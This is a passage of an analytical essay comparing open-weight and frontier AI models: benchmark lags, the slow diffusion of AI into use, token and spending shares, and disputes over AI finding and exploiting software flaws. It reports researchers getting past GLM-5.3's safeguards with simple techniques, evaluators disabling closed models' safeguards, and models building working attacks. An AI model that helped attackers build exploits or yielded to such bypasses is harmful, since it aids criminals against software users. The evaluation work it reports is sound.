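|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
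| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning known flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

PortBench shows a gap between open and leading models that does not appear in the first two rows. CAISI wrote the test itself and kept it private, so Z.ai could not have trained on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. This is good evidence against Z.ai's claim, at least for this kind of programming.

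CAISI found that open-weight models lag further in general ability than in hacking, while Epoch's figures for 2026 show a longer lag in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's separate index of hacking tests and found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. CAISI and Epoch tested different models on different tests, so neither result shows that hacking skills generally spread faster or slower than others.

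### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two stronger open models came out within weeks of the July assessments. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the first, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

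In the same comparison, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress. But Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in about 20.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' main index, level with Kimi K3 and seven points above GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That left it a few points behind the leading closed models. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement to more reinforcement learning and new practice environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

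In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a shorter lag than Barry does. They liken GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, four months before GLM-5.3. They mean that both models can build complete attacks without human help, which is a looser comparison than matching scores across many tests. They also cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but that ranking does not show how close it came to Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous.

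Tests by the security firm Irregular provide a more independent check. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still trailed the leading models. Like the British results, this suggests that open models catch up on separate skills before they can reliably combine them in a long attack.

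### Models that nobody outside can test

Every lag here is measured from a closed model that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The delay before release can be as long as the lag itself. Epoch's data list o3 as published in December 2024 and released in April 2025, so counting from the first date adds nearly four months to a lag measured against o3.

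The right starting date for measuring the lag depends on the purpose. Someone studying public misuse would start from the day the closed model became publicly available. For defenders who get early access, the useful period starts sooner. For the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, the period starts when the developer first runs the model, a date outsiders usually do not know.

AISI and CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so they compared open models with versions that ordinary users cannot get. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Those techniques all failed against the protected Claude models. A criminal whose requests the best closed model refuses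 may therefore find an open model more useful, even if it is six months behind.

### A gap in months and a gap in ability

The same lag in months can mean a small or a large difference in what models can do, depending on how fast they are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that promotes open models, gives figures that make this clear. It uses data from METR, a group that measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The ratio between the two is then

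**2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74**

If the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open one can do tasks of about seven hours. If the length of tasks closed models can do instead doubled every 2.2 months and the lag stayed the same, the best open model could do only three-hour tasks, a quarter as long as the closed model's 12. Measuring only the lag in months would miss this wider gap.

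Mozilla also estimates that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is as doubtful as the line that reached zero on 3 December, because a single release can change either rate.

Sudden jumps in ability make it even harder to predict from the lag when open models will catch up. AISI recorded some of its largest ever increases in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its lag estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would make the same jump. The lag measures how long ago closed models first had the abilities that open models have now. Today's best closed model may have an ability that open developers copy within weeks or one that takes them years.

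## What slows the use of a capability once it exists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years software would read scans better than they could. But forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his 2025 essay of the same name with Sayash Kapoor. The expected growth doesn't seem to be because radiologists have a skill that AI lacks. The lag between closed and open-weight models indicates when more people could use a capability, but whether they do depends on much besides the model.

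### From a working model to a changed outcome

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays as well as a specialist, and a hospital wants to use it to treat patients sooner. The hospital needs access, which means being able to pay for the model and send it patients' data. It needs a usable product, such as software that fetches each X-ray from the archive and moves urgent cases to the front of the queue. Its radiologists need enough skill to know when to overrule the model. The hospital also has to reorganise their work, because the model saves little time if a doctor still examines every X-ray in full. It needs a medical regulator's permission. Finally, it needs physical inputs: an X-ray machine and, if the X-ray reveals a tumour, a surgeon and an operating theatre.

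If each of the six steps stops a fifth of the hospitals that reach it, about 26% (0.8⁶) get through all six. A single weak step can also limit the whole sequence. If regulators have licensed the product for only one hospital in 20, no more than 5% can benefit, however good the model becomes.

Weak steps also limit how much time AI can save. If a task takes up a fraction *f* of a process and AI does it *s* times as fast, the whole process takes

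**(1 − f) + f/s**

of the time it took before. Suppose a patient waits 20 days between referral and treatment, and reading the scan accounts for two of them, so *f* = 0.1. A model that works ten times as fast cuts the wait to 18.2 days, and one that works instantly cuts it to 18. The hospital gains 1.8 days from a good cheap model and about five more hours from the best model imaginable.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, report that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier technology had already made them fast. The actual bottlenecks tend to be harder to remove. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

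### The electrification of factories

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, describes the best-known historical case, the slow electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. The share took roughly another 20 years to reach half, and David finds no clear effect on manufacturing productivity before the 1920s.

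Much of the delay came from the layout of the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors initially used them to turn the same shafts, which saved relatively little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping its neighbours. But this required a new factory, and owners with a serviceable old one had good reason to wait. Manufacturing productivity grew faster once they rebuilt, and David links about half of its acceleration in the 1920s to the growth in electric motors.

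In this case a better motor would have helped very little in 1900, because the weak step was reorganising the work.

### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will follow a similar course, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own obstacles:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
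|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Uplift studies | Unreliable results; the final details that make a product usable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Time to learn; safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

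They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep improving quickly, because most of the limits lie outside the AI system, where better design can't remove them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes their argument that people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast, and that this also slowed the major technologies of the last 200 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" to mean actual use and "deployment" to mean mere availability, and they complain that people confuse the two. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically. The product's design had been limiting the use of a capability that was already available.

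Surveys of adoption can mislead in the same way. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but the survey counted software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Narayanan also cites an early estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He gives a resulting rise in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%, which assumes AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours.

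Narayanan and Kapoor's core claim is that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society. They call this claim very weak, and it is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't establish whether the chain takes two years or 40. Their estimate of decades rests mainly on comparisons with earlier technologies, so it depends on how well those comparisons hold for AI.

### Jeffrey Ding on national advantage

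The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about competition between countries. His *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023) distinguishes a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread innovations through its economy. On the second measure, he judged China to be far from a scientific and technological superpower. *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, the Economic Innovation Group's interview with Ding, introduces his theory as the view that being first to develop a technology matters less than people think. In this view, it matters more whether the technology is general-purpose, with uses in many industries, and how widely a country adopts it.

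One case in Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemicals but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding credits this to America's wider pool of mechanical engineers, who carried machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next. He thought the United States was also better placed to train the broad workforce that AI needs.

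The theory favours the diffusion view when the outcome is economic growth. A country gains more if thousands of ordinary firms use a good model well than if one company owns the best one. But in September 2023 Ding told the Senate intelligence committee that his argument has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A single successful attack can cause great harm even if nobody else adopts the technology.

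### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

A factory owner had to buy a motor and often a new building, while a software company can change models by editing a line of code. Data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, suggest that many do. Its AI Gateway passes requests from customers' applications to models from many developers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 1% in April 2026 to about a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. In July, 81% of tokens went through models added to the gateway in the previous six months. Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that by November Vercel put the half-life of a model at six weeks.

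But these customers had already built products around AI and were replacing one part. A closer historical parallel is a factory that already has a motor on each machine and buys better ones. We can therefore learn from Vercel's data that a better or cheaper model reaches existing users within weeks, but very little about how quickly a hospital or a town council starts using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede only that instant availability has probably made adoption slightly faster.

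AI may also do some of the adapting itself. A coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, whereas a factory motor could not redesign the factory. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. This is good evidence that the product step is getting easier. It is weaker evidence about the later steps, since an agent can draft an application to a regulator but cannot approve it. OpenAI still sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and with farmers directly. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

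The strongest reply is that one person can run thousands of copies of a model, so large effects don't require many people to adopt it. Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude sent nearly 3 million requests in a single day. Legitimate use is also very uneven, so average use is a poor guide to what the heaviest users can do. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) cites a figure from the software company Portal26 that business users at the 99th percentile of AI spending spend 281 times as much as the median user.

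In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can cause harm with AI without going through slow organisational adoption. A fraudster, for example, doesn't need a regulator's approval or have to retrain staff. Their case that society can cope with misuse depends instead on preparation and on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. The writer Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, accepts their argument about jobs but not their argument about safety. His position is consistent, because the argument about jobs doesn't imply the one about safety.

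Even attackers face some obstacles to using a new capability. Criminals differ in skill, and armed forces have to train units and buy equipment. A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and Kapoor and Narayanan favour safeguards at those points, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Slow adoption therefore protects most against harms that depend on institutions or physical inputs, and least against harms that one person can commit with a computer.

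### What businesses reported in 2026

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary enormously depending on what the survey counts as use. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, about the same share as the year before. The US Census Bureau's survey, which includes many small firms, has always found far less use. In the summer of 2025, it found that just under a tenth of American firms had recently used AI to produce goods or services, when McKinsey's figure was 88%. The Census share has risen since.

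Use is also spreading within companies. In the McKinsey survey, 44% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI across the business, up from 38% a year earlier. The share scaling AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, rose from 27% to 40% among organisations with revenue above $1 billion but stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025. Only 6% credited AI with at least 5% of that profit and also called its value significant. In the previous year's survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% of this year's respondents said it had.

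McKinsey's breakdown of the 6% fits David's history well. Nearly three-quarters of these respondents said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. But there were only 92 of them, and companies already making money from AI may have more reason to redesign their work. McKinsey also sells advice on such redesigns. The survey is better evidence that personal gains don't automatically become profits than that redesigning work turns them into profits.

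Cost is still an obstacle. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. McKinsey's Michael Chui explains that the price per token has fallen, but companies' token use has grown even faster.

Frontier developers' revenue looks quite different from their customers' profits. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. Spending kept growing in 2026, at least among Vercel's customers, whose spending on models rose by 74% between May and July.

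These figures are compatible with the flat 37%. Revenue measures what customers pay, and companies often pay for a technology before they learn to profit from it. Much of the money comes from software firms and individual subscribers, who have fewer steps to complete than a hospital does. Competition can also lead companies to pass the benefit on to their customers as lower prices. The 37% counts companies that report any effect, so it would stay the same if those companies began to gain ten times as much.

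### Tokens and money

Open-weight and closed models can each claim to be winning the market, depending on the measure. One measure counts the tokens each model processes and the other counts what customers spend. On Vercel's gateway, the share of open-weight models in 2026 was:

| Month | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
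| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the token share had passed 70% for the first time.

The two columns differ because closed models' tokens cost more. In August, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens but 14% of spending, so their price per token was a quarter of the overall average. Closed models accounted for 44% of tokens and 86% of spending, which put their price at nearly twice the average and almost eight times that of open-weight models. If that ratio stayed the same, open-weight models would receive only about 23% of spending even with 70% of tokens.

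Customers pay more for harder work. In July, Anthropic received 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30% of the tokens. Within coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Customers can switch models easily, so habit alone is unlikely to explain the premium. Supporters of the frontier view can fairly cite this as evidence that many buyers don't consider cheap models good enough for their most valuable tasks.

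But open-weight models have begun to compete for those tasks. Their share of spending more than doubled in July, and nearly all of the growth came from Moonshot and Z.ai. Those companies' newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's, so customers were choosing them for something other than the lowest price.

Neither token counts nor spending captures a model's effect on the world. Token counts exaggerate the importance of models that write at length. Kimi K3, for example, used about 12 times as many tokens per request as an earlier Kimi model. They also count a token of entertainment the same as a token of legal advice, and a16z's *State of AI*, which reports on a study of 100 trillion tokens, notes that much of the use is roleplay. Spending understates the importance of cheap models. If a model gives a customer the same answer at a tenth of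 the price, the answer is just as useful, but the model's share of spending falls. Spending is an especially poor guide to misuse, since it leaves out criminals who run free models on their own computers.

The share also depends heavily on which company's customers are counted. OpenRouter, like Vercel, passes developers' requests to many models. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) uses OpenRouter data from one week in mid-2026 and reports that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens that could be assigned to a named model. Blake reports a share of 7.3% in July and 30.9% in November at Databricks, which manages data for large companies. In July, the share at Vercel was about five times the share at Databricks.

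OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed for comparing and switching models, so they are probably more willing than most to try cheap ones. Sacra's investment analysis *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes them replacing expensive frontier models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks. The volume going to Chinese models rose sevenfold between March and August. None of these services has data on what people type into ChatGPT or similar apps, so the evidence for the rise is much stronger than the evidence for how much these models are used overall. Tunguz notes that open models still account for only a fraction of all AI use.

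### American companies and Chinese models

The gateways also miss many people who use open-weight models. In November, the chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

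Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one of them is an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so this use would not appear in Chinese developers' sales. Vercel's figures for open-weight models cover only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so they leave out Qwen.

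The chairs conclude that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier in performance. Three companies are too few to show how widespread this use is. The chairs also say much of it is hard to track, since a company can rename an adapted model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

They compare the situation to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress received a warning about the equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Replacing an AI model, they say, can take months of work. The adaptation that makes a model useful also makes it harder to replace. A developer who sends ordinary requests through a gateway can switch in minutes with Vercel's one-line change, but a company that has trained a model on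 its own records and built its customer service around the result has to repeat much of that work.

The chairs' concern is also hard to reconcile with Ding's theory. If national advantage comes from wide adoption, American companies that improve their services with free Chinese models strengthen the American economy. The chairs reply, in effect, that access on these terms may not last. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies would keep the copies they had already downloaded but would have to find another supplier for the next generation.

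## Finding software flaws: the best models against cheap ones

Finding security flaws in software is a good test of the two views because a better model can have an effect quickly, without a factory or a regulator's permission, and other people can check whether a reported flaw exists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding flaws for general release. Within two days AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, replied that cheap models could do much of the same work.

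### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the FreeBSD operating system, gave an attacker complete control of any machine running its file-sharing service. Mythos Preview wrote a working attack exploiting this flaw without help.

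The team used a simple scaffold. They put each program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, read the code, ran the program to test their guesses and wrote reports. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

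The largest improvement was in building attacks. Anthropic gave two models a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the number of attempts at 250 and notes that Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a working attack by morning.

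Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers eventually, but they fear that attackers could gain first if developers release such models carelessly. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic's main reason for caution would therefore remain even if cheap models were shown to find flaws.

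### Five separate tasks

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, objects that Anthropic's account treats several tasks as one. A defender has to search a codebase for the parts worth examining, recognise the flaw in one of them, reject false alarms, and repair the code. An attacker has to build an attack instead of repairing the code. Each task may have its own performance ceiling, so a cheap model could be good enough for one and useless for another.

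### Recognising a flaw

AISLE first tested whether cheap models could recognize the flaw. It gave eight of them the one FreeBSD function that contained it, explained what the function did and where its data came from, and asked each to look for security problems. The models had no tools and answered a single request. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

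The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. It depends on a number so large that it wraps around and passes two checks that no number should be able to pass together. AISLE told the models to consider wraparound, which revealed much of the answer. Even so, only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, explained the whole flaw. Moonshot's Kimi K2 explained part of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

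In a third test, AISLE showed more than 25 models a short program that looked vulnerable but was safe. Several small models got it right and many expensive ones got it wrong, though GPT-OSS-120b, which did best on the OpenBSD flaw, also failed. Fort calls this pattern "jagged". He concedes that AISLE first ran this test in May 2025 and that Anthropic's newer Opus 4.6 passes it.

These results suggest that cheap models can recognize an obvious flaw. For a subtle one, a user wouldn't know in advance which cheap model to trust. Running all eight would help only if someone could then pick the one correct answer.

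### Rejecting false alarms

A model that called every piece of code flawed would have had a perfect score on AISLE's FreeBSD test. After a reader, Chase Brower, found that one of the models still reported the flaw in the repaired function, AISLE ran both versions through its models again. Six of them had three runs on each version:

| Model | Found the flaw in the original | Accepted the repaired code |
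|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The other models often invented a way round the repair that the code doesn't allow.

False alarms matter so much because most code is sound. Suppose that ten files out of 35,000 contain a serious flaw, and that a model flags all ten, along with 5% of the sound files. It would produce about 1,750 false alarms, and only one report in 176 would be real. If it flagged only 0.1% of the sound files, there would be about 35 false alarms, and more than a fifth of the reports would be real. A maintainer would probably give up on the first list but could work with the second.

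Mythos Preview seems to be better at this step, though the evidence has gaps. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws found by its Claude models, including Mythos Preview. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those real. Help Net Security relayed a warning about earlier figures that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rate for the rest may be lower. Anthropic also counts a finding as real if someone had already reported it or if the maintainer won't fix it.

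Claude's judgements of severity were much less reliable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Some of the difference comes from facts that aren't in the code, such as whether an attacker would first need a privileged password.

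Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it is good at building attacks, since a working attack proves that the flaw exists. A scaffold can supply a similar check. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. With its help, the older Opus 4.6 reported 112 flaws to Firefox's developers, all of them real.

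### Searching the code

In AISLE's first experiment, the models didn't have to search for the right function, because AISLE had already isolated it. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, restored part of the search in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by giving five models the whole file containing each of the same two flaws. Three of the models were closed (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as open-source. Each model had eight attempts per flaw, and none of the 80 attempts gave a fully correct answer.

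The models did much better when Semgrep isolated the function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then identified the FreeBSD function and part of the flaw's mechanism in all eight attempts. For the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and Qwen each gave one complete explanation, while Gemini missed it every time.

Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, so its results can't show that Mythos would have succeeded under the same conditions. Eight attempts is also a small sample. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time, but would still be very useful to someone who could pay for a hundred runs. Anthropic had run its scaffold a thousand times on OpenBSD.

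*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) repeated the exercise with six flaws and again told the models which file to read. GPT-5.5 found two, Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The paper concludes that public evidence cannot yet separate Mythos Preview's ability from the effects of Anthropic's scaffold and search budget.

One result suggests that the scaffold matters a great deal. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. But according to a second-hand summary, *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, it found both flaws in all three attempts when a scaffold divided the files into smaller chunks. If the summary is right, Opus 4.6 could already find the OpenBSD flaw but needed help to look at the right few lines.

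### AISLE's whole-codebase scanner

AISLE next built a scanner that didn't need anyone to choose which function to examine. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the three stages each file goes through. First, a cheap model writes a briefing on the file, including where outside data enters. A second request uses the briefing to look for flaws. Further requests, which can search the rest of the code, then challenge each finding over several rounds, and a final request decides whether to accept it. The default model was GPT-5.4-nano, which is closed but was the cheapest OpenAI sold.

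AISLE tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs, and GPT-OSS-20b found it in two. Both accepted the repaired version every time, although GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly rejected the repaired function in all three runs of the earlier test. The model hadn't changed, so its improvement must have come from the scaffold, or from luck, given how few runs there were.

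AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system), which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and AISLE reported others, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. The model fees for that weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, were less than $100, or under a third of a cent per file.

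That figure leaves out the time of the people who reviewed the findings, which probably cost more than the models. Fort doesn't report that the scanner found the subtle OpenBSD flaw, and he expects it to miss many of the complex flaws that AISLE's full system can find. Cheap models can therefore search an entire codebase for plain flaws, but AISLE's published tests don't show that these models can find subtle ones without help.

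### Repairing code and building attacks

There is less evidence about repairing flaws than about finding them. GPT-OSS-120b proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD adopted, so writing a short fix may not need an expensive model. Getting a fix into use takes longer than writing it. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November, it knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Maintainers have to confirm each flaw, test the fix and release it, and they receive more reports than they can easily handle.

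The strongest model's advantage is clearest in building attacks. AISLE asked cheap models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave sensible outlines. But the flaw leaves very little room for the attacker's instructions, and none of them thought of Mythos Preview's way around that limit. Several suggested other ways, which AISLE did not test. Fort accepts that Mythos Preview may be ahead in this inventive step.

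Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model can build attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Open-weight models were further behind. GLM-5.2, for example, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on CAISI's run of ExploitBench.

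Fort argues that defenders don't need this skill, because repairing a flaw blocks every attack that depends on it. He is largely right, although a working attack also helps defenders confirm a flaw and decide which repairs are urgent. Attackers do need the skill, so a frontier model could matter much more to them than to defenders, even if both use it on the same flaws.

### The argument over curl

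In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Daniel Stenberg (2026) writes that a Mythos scan reported five security flaws as confirmed in curl, the data-transfer program he maintains, which runs on billions of devices. His team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws better than the AI tools that had scanned curl before it.

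Those earlier tools, including AISLE's, had already removed many of the easy-to-find flaws, so a short list was unsurprising. But Mythos also missed some. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 more flaws, which people found in a community effort after the Mythos scan.

In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws and sometimes beats it. FreeBSD's public notices credited AISLE and Anthropic with finding three flaws each. An April 2026 release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, credited AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one of the same five. A critic objected that AISLE had been scanning curl for months, while Mythos had only one attempt. AISLE's founder replied that his company had found six more flaws in curl after curl's developers fixed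 what Mythos reported.

That answers the complaint about timing, but the comparison is still uneven because a second search can find only what the first one missed. It proves that Mythos missed six flaws, but it doesn't show which system would have found more from the same starting point. Public credits also don't record how much each company spent or how hard it searched. And AISLE's full system uses a range of models, which have included Anthropic's. AISLE's record is good evidence that a scaffold around publicly available models can rival a restricted model at finding flaws, but weaker evidence that cheap models can.

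Each company's conclusion suits its business. Anthropic, which sells access to models, credits the model, while AISLE credits the system it sells, which can run on other companies' models. Semgrep, whose software uses fixed rules to narrow down code, found that models do better when such software chooses what they look at. Outsiders can check some of this, since AISLE published its transcripts and Semgrep its scores. Anthropic has published digital fingerprints of its undisclosed findings, which will let others confirm later that it hasn't altered them. Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the public has to take Anthropic's word until it releases the details.

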